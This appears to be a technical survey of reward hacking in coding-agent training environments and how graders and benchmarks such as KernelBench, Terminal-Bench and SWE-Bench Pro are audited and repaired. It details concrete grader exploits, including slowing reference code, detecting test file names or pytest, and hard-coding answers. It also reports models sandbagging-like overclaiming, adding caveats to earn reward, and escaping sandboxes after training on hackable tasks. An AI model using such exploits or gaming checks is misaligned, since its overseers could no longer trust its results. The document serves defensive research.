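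Unlike a model in training, the hacker can read the grader's code. This helps a fairly weak model find exploits that a stronger one might later find without the code. Zhong and colleagues give an example from KernelBench, where the agent writes programs for graphics processors and the grader measures how much faster they run than a reference program. The hacker slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found this exploit.

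When a fixer repairs code that many tasks use, it adds the repair to a shared repository, and the fixers for other tasks merge it before the next attack. The final grader for the first KernelBench task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. One of these repairs made the random seeds for the test inputs unpredictable, so a program couldn't prepare answers in advance.

The KernelBench run also showed why a solver has to confirm each patch. To save time, the researchers checked patches only against the reference solution. While blocking some exploits, the fixers also blocked load_inline, a function that the task instructions recommend for compiling custom code. The reference solution still passed because it never calls load_inline, but the final grader rejected every honest solution in the researchers' test.

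One fixer noticed and corrected the fault, but later merges from the shared repository overwrote the correction. After the run, the researchers showed the fixer the honest solutions that had failed and asked it to relax the restrictions. The grader then accepted 98% of honest solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same share as before any patching, and still rejected every attack in the test.

The loop used Gemini 3 Flash as both the hacker and the fixer. The table shows how the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did against the original and patched graders.

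| Test | Original | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: attacks using known exploits | 62% succeed | 0% succeed |
| KernelBench: attacks without hints | 76% succeed | 0% succeed |
| KernelBench: honest attempts | 98% pass | 98% pass |
| Terminal-Bench: attacks using known exploits | 50% succeed | 39% succeed |
| Terminal-Bench: attacks without hints | 39% succeed | 17% succeed |
| Terminal-Bench: honest attempts | 76% pass | 65% pass |

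KernelBench did better largely because its tasks share one grading program. Fixers working on 45 tasks added repairs to the same code, and the researchers tested the result on one task. The 77 Terminal-Bench tasks have different tests, so a repair for one often doesn't protect another. The known Terminal-Bench exploits also came from human researchers, and the hacker model often missed their ways of hijacking the grader's tools and packages.

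Some Terminal-Bench tasks can't have a sound grader in their present form. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

On Terminal-Bench, about one in seven honest attempts that would previously have passed now fails, which is a serious drawback. In a task about debugging a statistical model, for example, the fixer added a check that compared a solution's intermediate calculations with the reference's. This stopped agents from faking the result, but it also rejected solutions that had changed the calculation for a good reason.

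The 0% on KernelBench is also somewhat uncertain. With no successes in 133 attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2%, and the attacks used only 15 known strategies.

### Isolating the grader before the attacks

In October 2026, several of the same researchers published a successor, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). They first move the grader to a separate sandbox. They run the reference solution, record which files it changes, and use that to list the files to copy across for grading. The fixer can then change this list as well as the grader.

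They also check each patch in three ways. A reviewing model looks for changes that weaken the grader or alter the task. All the stored honest solutions must pass, and then a solver that hasn't seen them must complete the task. In one task, a patch passed with all 11 stored solutions but failed with a new one because the grader no longer received a file it needed. The fixer restored the file and kept the defence.

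GPT-5.6 Luna did the hardening on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 then attacked them.

| State of the tasks | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without hints | Attacks using known exploits | Attacks by a model that reads the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate grader | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separate grader and full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

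Separating the grader stopped most of the known exploits, but the loop worked better against a model that had read the grader's code. That model still succeeded in 63.1% of its attempts, so the builder should keep the code secret even after hardening. On KernelBench, Opus 5's success rate was zero without the code and 81.1% with it.

Alternating between attacks and repairs also worked better than one large repair. For comparison, the researchers collected up to 15 successful exploits for each task and asked the fixer to patch them all at once. With the same checks on honest solutions, attacks without hints still succeeded 24.5% of the time, about twice the rate after the full loop.

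A task from astropy shows why. The fixer first allowed only the task's one source file to be sent for grading. The hacker then disabled a function from the numerical library NumPy that the tests used for comparisons. When the fixer wrote its own function, the hacker overwrote that too, so the fixer put the comparisons directly into the tests. In later attacks, the hacker made up answers for the test cases or ended the tests early, and the fixer made further repairs. The single large repair left the NumPy function in place. Opus 5 beat that version in all three attempts and the loop's version in none.

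The two papers disagree about how common exploits were in the original audit. Zhong and colleagues report that 16% of tasks were hackable, including 13 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Zeng and colleagues report 22% (409 of 1,860), including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Both groups count the same 3,632 exploits and the same 238 SETA tasks. Their counts differ only for the Terminal-Bench collections, which overlap, so the researchers may have removed duplicates differently. Until they explain the difference, the rate is best read as a range of 16% to 22%.

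### Checking repairs by running them

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tests whether models can reliably judge exploits and repairs. The November 2026 version covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the attacker saw the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, then wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the task. Rajan ran the patches and compared each passing patch's behavior with the reference solution's on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference.

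| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Difference on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate depends heavily on the attacker, not only on the tests. The right-hand column is a stricter measure of wrong fixes, because two valid solutions can behave differently in cases the issue doesn't cover.

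The patches had to be compared with the reference because some of the "exploits" were correct fixes. Sonnet 4 passed 14 tasks, but on three of them it had only reproduced the reference fix. Sonnet 5.5 wrote 91 passing patches without seeing the reference, and 28 of them matched it, perhaps because the easiest way to pass a task with a small bug is to fix the bug.

The sample was small and not random. Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset and dropped one whose reference solution failed. The remaining 49 came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Even if those 49 had been chosen at random, a result of 22.4% would be consistent with a true rate of about 13% to 36%.

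Rajan then asked a model to write tests that would block the exploits. The reference solution failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on it (61.9%). Some of those tests used the wrong import path, and one required a function to do the opposite of what its documentation said. In a run that didn't check the new tests against the reference solution, a model judge reported that they had repaired 7 of 8 hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

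Eight tasks are too few to estimate the judge's error rate precisely, but its individual verdicts show how it went wrong. Across four versions of the repair process, it judged a test to have blocked an exploit 92 times.

| Result when run | Meaning | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference passes, exploit fails | The test blocks the exploit | 31 |
| Reference fails | The test rejects correct work | 14 |
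| Reference and exploit both pass | The test blocks nothing | 16 |
| No clear result | The repair is unconfirmed | 31 |

A repair should therefore count only if the reference solution passes and the exploit fails when the builder runs both. An error or a skipped test isn't a pass. Rajan learned this from two faults in the audit's software, neither of which produced an error message. One supplied the wrong exploit text to three of the four repair runs, and the other applied only part of a patch and ran the tests anyway.

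The builder should also run different honest solutions, as Zeng and colleagues do, because a check that used only the reference and the exploit would have missed the load_inline failure on KernelBench.

For tasks that produce data, the builder can look for weak graders without using a model. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and corrupted them by adding noise, changing the scale or removing values. Five graders accepted output that was clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward when other essential values were missing. An agent told to cheat had earned no rewards on 61 tasks from the same collection, including four of these five, so corrupting known answers can reveal faults that an attacker misses.

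### Wrong fixes that had already earned rewards

Rajan also checked successful rollouts from three public training sets. The patches in these rollouts had passed the tests, so a model trained on them would imitate any mistakes they contained.

| Training set | Patches compared | Judged to be wrong fixes |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces, from NVIDIA | 384 | 2.3% |

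For SWE-smith, 19.4% of patches behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the issue. A model reviewed these patches and judged most of them harmless or unclear. Other model reviews estimated the share of wrong fixes at between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person labelled the cases, and the SWE-smith and R2E-Gym samples came from selected projects.

Some of the wrong fixes targeted the tests. One skipped the exact path that a test checked, and another detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table. Other fixes were incomplete or harmful, such as one that removed a login service's requirement for a secure connection.

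These rates are well below the 26% of wrong patches in the SWE-Gym experiment described earlier, but the figures measure different faults. That experiment counted patches that broke working behavior, while Rajan looked mainly at cases in the issue.

A later search brought the number of wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data to 324. For each of 290 of these, Rajan produced a test that the reference passed and the wrong fix failed. The same approach found exploits in 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks and in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-Bench Pro V2, which had already been extensively repaired. One patch for SWE-Bench Pro V2 was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

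### Whether leaky graders harm training

Exploitable graders could harm training by teaching a model to cheat more widely or by making it worse at the intended work. The evidence for these two harms comes from very different experiments.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments which allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what the developers intended. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training for its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding needless caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty.

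In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for reward hacking, broken tasks or incorrect settings, and required each one to pass a new review before it returned to training. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

To test the effect of such flaws, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments known to be hackable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model didn't behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that extensive reward hacking can cause wider harm. But all 80 environments were hackable, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few hackable tasks would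 do in a large, mostly sound set.

Other experiments have given weaker results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* partially reproduces an earlier Anthropic experiment with open models, while *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports hacking without the severe wider effects. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to exploit coding tasks unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. After training on example exploits, one of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used new kinds of exploit about 25% of the time without being asked, while the comparable Qwen model did so less than 5% of the time. If one model trains on a set of tasks without hacking them, that is therefore only weak evidence that the tasks are safe for another model.

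The effect on ordinary coding ability is easier to measure. Liu and colleagues found that 5,351 of 17,861 tasks from three public sets gave full reward to a plausible wrong patch. They strengthened the tests, then trained the same model on 4,889 of these tasks with either the old tests or the new ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, made a similar comparison on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and chose the main analysis and the threshold for a meaningful difference in advance.

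| | Liu and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 4,889 repository tasks, all with tests that accept a wrong patch | 250 short problems, 77 with a measured leak |
| Model in the main comparison | 4 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Repeated training runs | Mostly one | Five for each set of tests |
| Result on held-out problems | 59.1% with stronger tests at step 200; no more than 55.5% with old tests through step 350 | Stronger tests ahead by 0.20 points at step 400 |

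In Zhang's experiment, the upper limit on the difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point threshold. The small difference is more convincing because Zhang used the same kind of tests for training and for the final evaluation, so the scoring should have favoured the stronger tests.

That experiment also rewarded few incorrect programs. About 8.8% of the rewarded programs failed the stronger tests, and an audit judged roughly half of those to be wrong, so only about 4% of rewards went to programs with confirmed mistakes. The share of false accepts didn't grow during training, and the untrained model had already made many of the same mistakes. The problems were also short and involved no tools, so the model had little opportunity to learn the more elaborate exploits that agents use.

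Liu and colleagues chose only tasks with loose tests, so their result probably overstates the gain from strengthening the tests in an average task set. They also ran most comparisons only once. Still, a gap of at least 3.6 points is large enough to make test repair worthwhile for coding agents, especially when an audit finds many wrong fixes. The old tests would have looked better judged by reward alone, because they counted false successes. By step 250, the model passed every attempt on 40.9% of tasks with the old tests and 29.0% with the new ones.

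Zhang also found a way to decide which tests to repair first. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 solutions per problem and measured how many of those that passed the old tests failed the stronger ones. This closely predicted where false rewards would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 means an identical ordering). The method needs stronger tests for comparison, but a builder could write them for a sample of tasks before deciding whether to strengthen the rest.

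Patches should also leave the honest task solvable. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the hidden word "silver" spread fastest when the stated task was almost impossible, and more slowly when the model could steadily improve at the task. A new rule banning the letter "v" conflicted with the hidden word, but it made the honest task harder and encouraged the exploit anyway. The model was very small and the reward was artificial, so the exact speeds may not carry over to coding. The result is still another reason to measure the honest pass rate again after each patch.

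### A patch that recognises the test file

Suppose the builder gives a hacker model the configuration-file task and its hidden tests. Both fail-to-pass tests use a file called "app.conf". The hacker writes a patch that checks for that name, and only then handles a missing final newline and gives the warning. The patch passes all 182 tests, but a file with any other name still loses its last line if the final newline is missing.

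A model in training can't read the hidden tests, but it might guess the file name if the library's visible tests also use "app.conf". Rajan found a similar patch for the web framework Django that worked only with the exact security settings and file name in the test.

The builder adds a test with a new file name and a value that the agent can't know in advance:

```python
def test_unfamiliar_file(tmp_path):
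    path = tmp_path / f"{uuid4().hex}.conf"
    port = randrange(1024, 65536)
    path.write_text(f"host = db1\nport = {port}")

    with pytest.warns(UserWarning):
        assert load(path)["port"] == port
```

A second version checks load_many(). The random values don't make the result flaky, because a correct repair works with all of them. The instruction needs no change, since it already requires the library to read the last line of any configuration file.

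The builder then runs the new tests on the reference solution, the exploit and other submissions.

| Submission | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched code | Fails | Fails |
| Reference solution | Passes | Passes |
| Patch that recognises "app.conf" | Passes | Fails |
| Honest patch that repairs load() and load_many() separately | Passes | Passes |

The hacker gets another attempt and writes a patch that repairs the file only when it detects that pytest, the test program, is running. Rajan found a similar patch for astropy that behaved correctly only when one of two named tests called it. The builder changes the new tests to load the file in a separate Python process, which returns the result without importing pytest or mentioning the test's name.

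The second exploit now fails and the reference still passes. The builder also reads the ten successful patches from the last set of rollouts, confirms that none of them is an exploit, and runs them through the new grader, which passes all ten.

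## Auditing and repairing a finished task set

The configuration-file task has now passed every check, but its builder can't treat it as finished. Stronger models reach parts of a task that weaker ones didn't, and the packages, websites and machines it depends on change after release.

Stronger models exposed flaws in CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Early agents often got stuck on conflicting package versions and never reached the later steps. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues read the logs of agents that could complete nearly all the tasks. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20; four tasks had both. One question required the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting library's default colour order. Another required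 the highest value on an axis, but the reference answer was the lowest. A third task needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

Faulty tasks can get through even careful checks. Before Terminal-Bench 2.0 was released, people and language models reviewed its command-line tasks, and testers tried to exploit them. Within months, the benchmark had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks as Software*).

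Records this detailed are rare for private training environments, and Barber and Denain describe the market for them as "largely behind closed doors". In *I Don’t Want Your Janky Harness / Environment bro*, Auriel W describes common faults in vendors' environments, based on experience of reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, but gives no counts. In one example, a simulated sales database returns outdated records when it is busy. The agent follows the correct procedure using the wrong data, loses the reward and learns to avoid that procedure.

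The best available evidence therefore comes from repairs to public benchmarks, whose tasks have the same parts as training tasks.

### How engineers repaired SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues released SWE-Bench Pro V2 in October 2026. They repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks and discarded 89. The other 251 received only the improvements to grading code that applied to every task.

An early automated audit flagged 387 tasks. Engineers revised them and repeated the audit until about 700 of the 731 passed. Two later audits still flagged 200 tasks, so a pass from a model reviewer is weak evidence that a task is sound.

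In the first of these later audits, a language model compared each instruction with the tests and reference solution, without running anything. It flagged 161 tasks, and a person marked the most urgent. In the second, four combinations of model and agent program attempted every task, and a model judge decided whether the model or the task had caused each failure. The second audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed.

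The attempts revealed a typical problem in a task from vuls, a security scanner, which asks the agent to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, two of the agents followed the instruction and reported the folder name, "Sample.app". The hidden test required "Sample", because the reference solution removed ".app". No agent had solved the original task, but after the engineers added the missing fact to the instruction, all five systems in a later comparison solved it.

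Twenty-three engineers ruled on every flag, each in a programming language they use professionally. They required the instruction to state any new behaviour that a hidden test checked, but not how the reference solution implemented it. For each claim, they recorded whether it held fully, partly or not at all, and cited the relevant line. They edited faulty instructions and removed tasks with faulty tests, graders or images.

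A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the edited instruction. The edit went into the release only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a much stronger check than rereading the text, though one engineer's success doesn't prove that every competent reader would make the same choices.

A final review of the whole set changed 340 more tasks: 116 instructions, one test and 223 tasks' grading files.

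Dan and colleagues report that the engineers spent 404 hours ruling on the flags, or about two hours per flagged task. In one passage, they include the blind re-implementations in this figure. They give no hours for the earlier revisions or the final review, so the whole campaign probably took longer.

### Where the defects came from

Dan and colleagues count each task once, under the defect that its main edit addressed. The last column matches their categories to the parts of construction.

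| Defect | Repaired | Discarded | Part of construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction gives away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 | Instruction |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Instruction or grader, depending on which is wrong |
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | Instruction, or grader if the test checks an incidental detail |
| Tests check too little, or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | Grader |
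| Grading setup or container decides the result | 228 | 19 | Mostly grader, sometimes sandbox or dependencies |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Mostly wording of the instruction |
| Total | 391 | 89 | |

The total overstates how many tasks gave wrong grades. In 223 of the repaired tasks, the only individual change was to grading files, such as a script that now runs the tests for one package instead of the whole repository. Another 15 edits reworded instructions without fixing a defect. Excluding these two categories leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark. This is close to OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, although the two counts use different definitions.

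The engineers didn't write new tests, so they discarded nearly every task with weak ones. In one task from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, the agent had to add a cache. The tests covered only what happened when the cache failed, so a function that always returned "false" passed. Another 16 discarded tasks required every test in a named file to pass, so an unrelated flaky test could fail a correct solution.

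Dan and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the repairs worked. They report on 27 instruction repairs, 18 of them to tasks that every earlier set-up had failed. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18 tasks.

SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark, changed much less. Dan and colleagues report that its builders started from public complaints and outside audits, refined 102 tasks and checked the changes with trial runs by models. They also blocked leaks by cutting off access to code-hosting sites and hiding leftover test files. After that, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes.

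Starting from complaints takes less work, but it can miss tasks that no one has reported. A model's trial run is also a weaker check than a blind attempt by a person.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench 2.1, released in May 2026, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Buchanan and colleagues sort the defects into three types, whose shares add up to more than 100% because some tasks had several defects.

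| Defect | Tasks | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and grader disagree | 16 (57%) | The grader requires an unstated detail or rejects a valid solution |
| Task drift | 12 (43%) | A package, online service or web page changed |
| Environment trouble | 8 (29%) | The task has too little time, memory or processing power |

The benchmark's fixed, ready-made images didn't prevent drift because tasks could still reach the internet. The release note, Terminal-Bench (2026), counts nine drifted tasks rather than 12, so the number depends partly on how the maintainers classify a fault.

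Buchanan and colleagues divided the audit among three agents. The first collected the task's files, earlier attempts and users' reports. The second identified the defect and drafted a repair. The third ran the reference solution, looked for missing evidence and challenged the diagnosis. The agents could only propose changes, which a maintainer had to approve.

For tasks with too few resources, the maintainers set a minimum of 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader needed when run. If the solution and grader needed 4 gigabytes of memory, the task would get at least 6. The maintainers changed only the limits that were too tight and otherwise stayed close to the task author's original figures. The rule protects a known solution from small variations between machines, but a valid approach that needs twice as much memory as the reference solution could still fail.

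### Effects on scores, ranks and time limits

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and agent program on both versions. Scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and ranks by up to three places. The overall order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code gained the most, while the two weakest combinations scored lower after the repairs.

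Across all the agents, pass rates rose on 17 of the repaired tasks, fell on 10 and didn't change on one. Some of the small differences are probably noise. Five tasks accounted for 62.7% of the total change, counting rises and falls alike. On one of them, which asks for a program that runs in both C and Python, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80%, mostly because the old grader had rejected valid solutions. Someone building a training set could easily have taken the 5% pass rate as a sign that the task was usefully hard.

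The largest fall, from 53.3% to 36.7%, was on overfull-hbox, a typesetting task. A broken build had left the old grader without the data it needed for comparison, so it accepted wrong answers.

These faults also wasted compute. The earlier conference version of *Benchmarks as Software* reports that 28.8% of the tokens in failed attempts on the changed tasks went to work that version 2.1 shows to be solvable.

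Even on the repaired tasks, more than half of all failed attempts ran out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, although different models ran in each. The researchers then allowed some agents up to 32 times the normal time limit. Under the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, a basic agent program, but the extra time closed that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

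Most of the apparent difference in ability between the two agent programs was therefore a difference in speed. Even with extra time, the small open models still left many tasks unsolved. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version, gives every task eight hours, which frontier models rarely use up. Such a long limit suits a benchmark, but in training a few very slow rollouts can delay a whole group.

### What models and people caught

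According to the final repairs, 57.1% of the tasks flagged by the automated audit of Terminal-Bench needed repair (its precision), and the audit flagged 71.4% of the tasks that needed repair (its recall). With 28 repaired tasks, this means the audit flagged 35 tasks, 20 of them correctly, and missed 8. The repairs were chosen partly using the audit, so its accuracy on a new task set might be lower.

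A test on Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks, partly avoids this problem because people reviewed all 34 sampled tasks, whether or not the audit had flagged them. They confirmed 12 of the audit's 14 flags and found faults it had missed, including a wrong reference answer, a grader whose result changed between runs, and a question with two plausible answers. Finding such faults may take expert knowledge or repeated runs.

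Cheaper models agreed fairly well on whether a task had a defect, but poorly on whether the cause was drift. Rerunning the reference solution was a more reliable way to detect drift. A builder can schedule these reruns without using a model, and the first failure after months of passes is a strong sign that something outside the task has changed.

The SWE-Bench Pro audits also raised false alarms. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, and 26 of the rejected flags claimed that the instruction gave away the solution. Missed defects were a larger problem. Only 25 of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements came from confirmed flags, and the other 94 came from the final review. Dan and colleagues don't specify whether people or models did that review, so these counts can't show which are better at finding such gaps.

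The evidence favours having models choose what people should read while people decide what to change. Zhang and colleagues relied more heavily on models in their audit of SWE-Gym, where models made the rulings and people checked only a sample. The model calls cost at least $1.30 per task, excluding some of the agent runs. When they re-examined 79 randomly chosen tasks that the audit had cleared, they found two with tests that rejected correct work, and the models disagreed about one of those. At that cost, this approach is practical for tens of thousands of training tasks, where two hours of an engineer's time for each flag would be too much.

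Defects remain even after several rounds of repair. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit that ran deliberately corrupted outputs through existing graders. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the graders for 6 of the 66 audited tasks accepted an output that reviewers confirmed was wrong.

### Repair, discard or replace

Repair often fails. Zhang and colleagues tried to repair SWE-Gym tasks by adding missing requirements to the instruction, and only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded. Most of the others failed a check, such as the check that the new instruction doesn't give away the solution. The researchers had already removed 471 tasks that no change to the instruction could fix.

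Discarding a faulty task takes almost no work, but it can change the character of the set. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) found that removing every task flagged for exploits during training left 5 of 256 tasks, whereas repairing the flagged tasks kept all 256.

Replacing a faulty task with a new one can introduce new mistakes. *WorkRover* (2026) compares repairing faulty tasks with regenerating them under the same budget limits, using automatically generated workplace tasks. Before any repair, 49.8% of the tasks passed validation. Repair raised this to 74.8%, and regeneration raised it to 68.8%. Many repairs required changing two parts together, such as the starting data and the grader.

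Whether to repair or discard a flagged task may depend on cost. At Foody's rate of $150 an hour for expert labour, 404 hours comes to about $60,600, or $300 per flagged task. That is reasonable for a task that costs $2,000 to replace, but excessive for one a program can mine from GitHub for a few dollars. Builders with many candidates can discard freely and repair only the tasks a model can fix. Liu and colleagues kept 7,500 of 17,861 working tasks after rewriting 1,233 instructions, and *T1* (2026), a report on training command-line agents, describes instruction-only repairs to 6,875 generated tasks.

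Discarding and replacing flawed tasks may also account for most of the benefit for training. Only 42 of the 512 tasks in Zhang and colleagues' audited training set had repaired instructions, so the improvement they measured came mainly from replacing flawed tasks with sound ones.

| Situation | Usual choice |
|---|---|
| The instruction omits a fact that gives nothing away | Add the fact and have someone solve the task blind |
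| A test requires an incidental detail | Loosen the test, or discard the task |
| The tests miss part of the work | Strengthen the tests if several correct solutions are available to check them, otherwise discard |
| An outside package or service changed | Store a working copy in the image, or discard |
| The answer is available in the environment | Remove it, or discard if the task needs that file |
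| Every model solves the task every time | Replace it with a harder one |

Maintainers disagree most about whether to change the instruction or the test when the two conflict. Dan and colleagues never loosened a test to fit an instruction, because that would change what the benchmark measures. Z.ai, which had published an earlier repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0, also edited instructions. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because stating what the grader expects in the instruction can tell the agent part of the answer.

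For training, loosening an unfair test seems better than adding the missing requirement to the instruction. A training set has no published scores that a changed test could invalidate, and a longer instruction may remove the step the model is meant to learn. The old test should stay if a careful programmer could work out the requirement from the repository.

Whoever changes a task also has to decide which old results are still usable. Terminal-Bench now indicates this in its version numbers. If the first number changes, as from 3 to 4, the agents must run again because the set of tasks or a task's instruction, tools or resources changed. If the second changes, only the grading must be repeated, and if the third changes, old results remain valid. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight: two that every recent model solved, two that models refused to attempt, two with public solutions and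 two with unresolved faults.

### A correct rewrite that an old test rejects

Suppose a stronger model passes the configuration-file task in 51 of 64 attempts. The builder reads the 13 failures. In nine of them, the model deleted the faulty internal function, split_lines, and used Python's built-in method for splitting text into lines. The library then works correctly, but one of the 180 older tests fails because it checks that load() calls split_lines.

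The previous checks could not reveal this fault because the reference solution keeps the function and no earlier rollout had removed it. The builder deletes the check for the internal call and keeps the rest of the test, which compares the settings that load() returns. The builder does not tell the agent to keep split_lines, because that instruction would reveal where the bug is.

The reference solution still passes, and the untouched code and both known exploits still fail. Only the grader has changed, so the builder regrades the 64 saved patches without running the model again, and 60 now pass.

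The task's old pass rate of 80% was just within Microsoft AI's upper limit for training tasks, and training on it would have discouraged nine correct solutions. The corrected rate of 94% makes the task too easy for this model, so the builder keeps it for training smaller models and gives this one a harder task.

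## Comparison with software-engineering and machine learning research benchmarks

By late 2026, the best models solve nearly every task on some coding benchmarks, but these benchmarks don't test whether a model can build such tasks. They give the model a working sandbox, an instruction and a grader, all of which an environment builder has to produce.

### What each benchmark supplies

SWE-bench gives the agent a GitHub issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. *SWE-MiniSandbox* reports that these come with installed dependencies, test commands, and scripts that check the agent's patch and compute the score. SWE-Bench Pro uses the same format for larger changes, but each task also has a human-written list of requirements and new interfaces, which leaves the agent less to work out. Terminal-Bench starts the agent in a container with a written goal and grades the container's final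 state. Its tasks, which include configuring software and recovering from failures, resemble a builder's daily work more than bug fixing does.

Benchmarks of machine learning research leave the method more open, but they still define success in advance. MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. RE-Bench, which METR released the same year, has seven research engineering problems that METR also gave to human experts. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) requires the agent to reproduce the results of 20 research papers by writing the code from scratch.

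*PostTrainBench* (2026) covers post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant or agent. According to *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent must deliver a trained model rather than the data to train one. *RLE-Bench* (2026) has 51 tasks in robot learning.

| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | What it hands back |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro | An issue, a repository, installed packages | A patch |
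| Terminal-Bench | A goal and a container | Files or a working system |
| MLE-bench | Data and the contest rules | Predictions |
| RE-Bench | Starting code, hardware, a scoring function | A solution with a better score |
| PaperBench | A research paper | Code that reproduces its results |
| PostTrainBench | A post-training goal | A trained model |
| RLE-Bench | An instruction, a simulator, a budget | A program in a required format |

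People wrote or chose the grader for every benchmark in the table. PaperBench leaves the most to the agent, which starts with a document and has to write all the code. But its builders still worked with the papers' authors to write a detailed rubric, which a model uses for grading.

### Scores in late 2026

The highest scores are on benchmarks that grade with hidden tests. The SWE-bench Verified figure below comes from R&D World (2026). FrontierCode 2.0, from the company Cognition, instead measures whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real project. Its figure comes from Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

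| Benchmark | Model | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | June 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, 642 tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | October 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, 51 hardest tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | October 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.6% | October 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | October 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | November 2026 |

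Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, and every task was solved by at least one of the systems that Dan and colleagues tested. They chose the 51 hardest tasks from those that at least two of five model families had failed. These tasks still separate weaker models (Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 52.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 58.8%), but not the top four systems.

The drop to 49.1% on FrontierCode suggests that passing tests is easier than writing code a maintainer would accept, though FrontierCode's tasks may also be harder in other ways. LibraryDesignBench, which measures how well agents design libraries for other agents to use, has a similar top score of 48.9%. Environment builders do comparable work when they design an agent's tools.

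Results on open-ended research are weaker still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models already knew of the method and did better, but did not fully solve the task.

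In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. An environment builder can similarly write software that runs but that an expert would reject.

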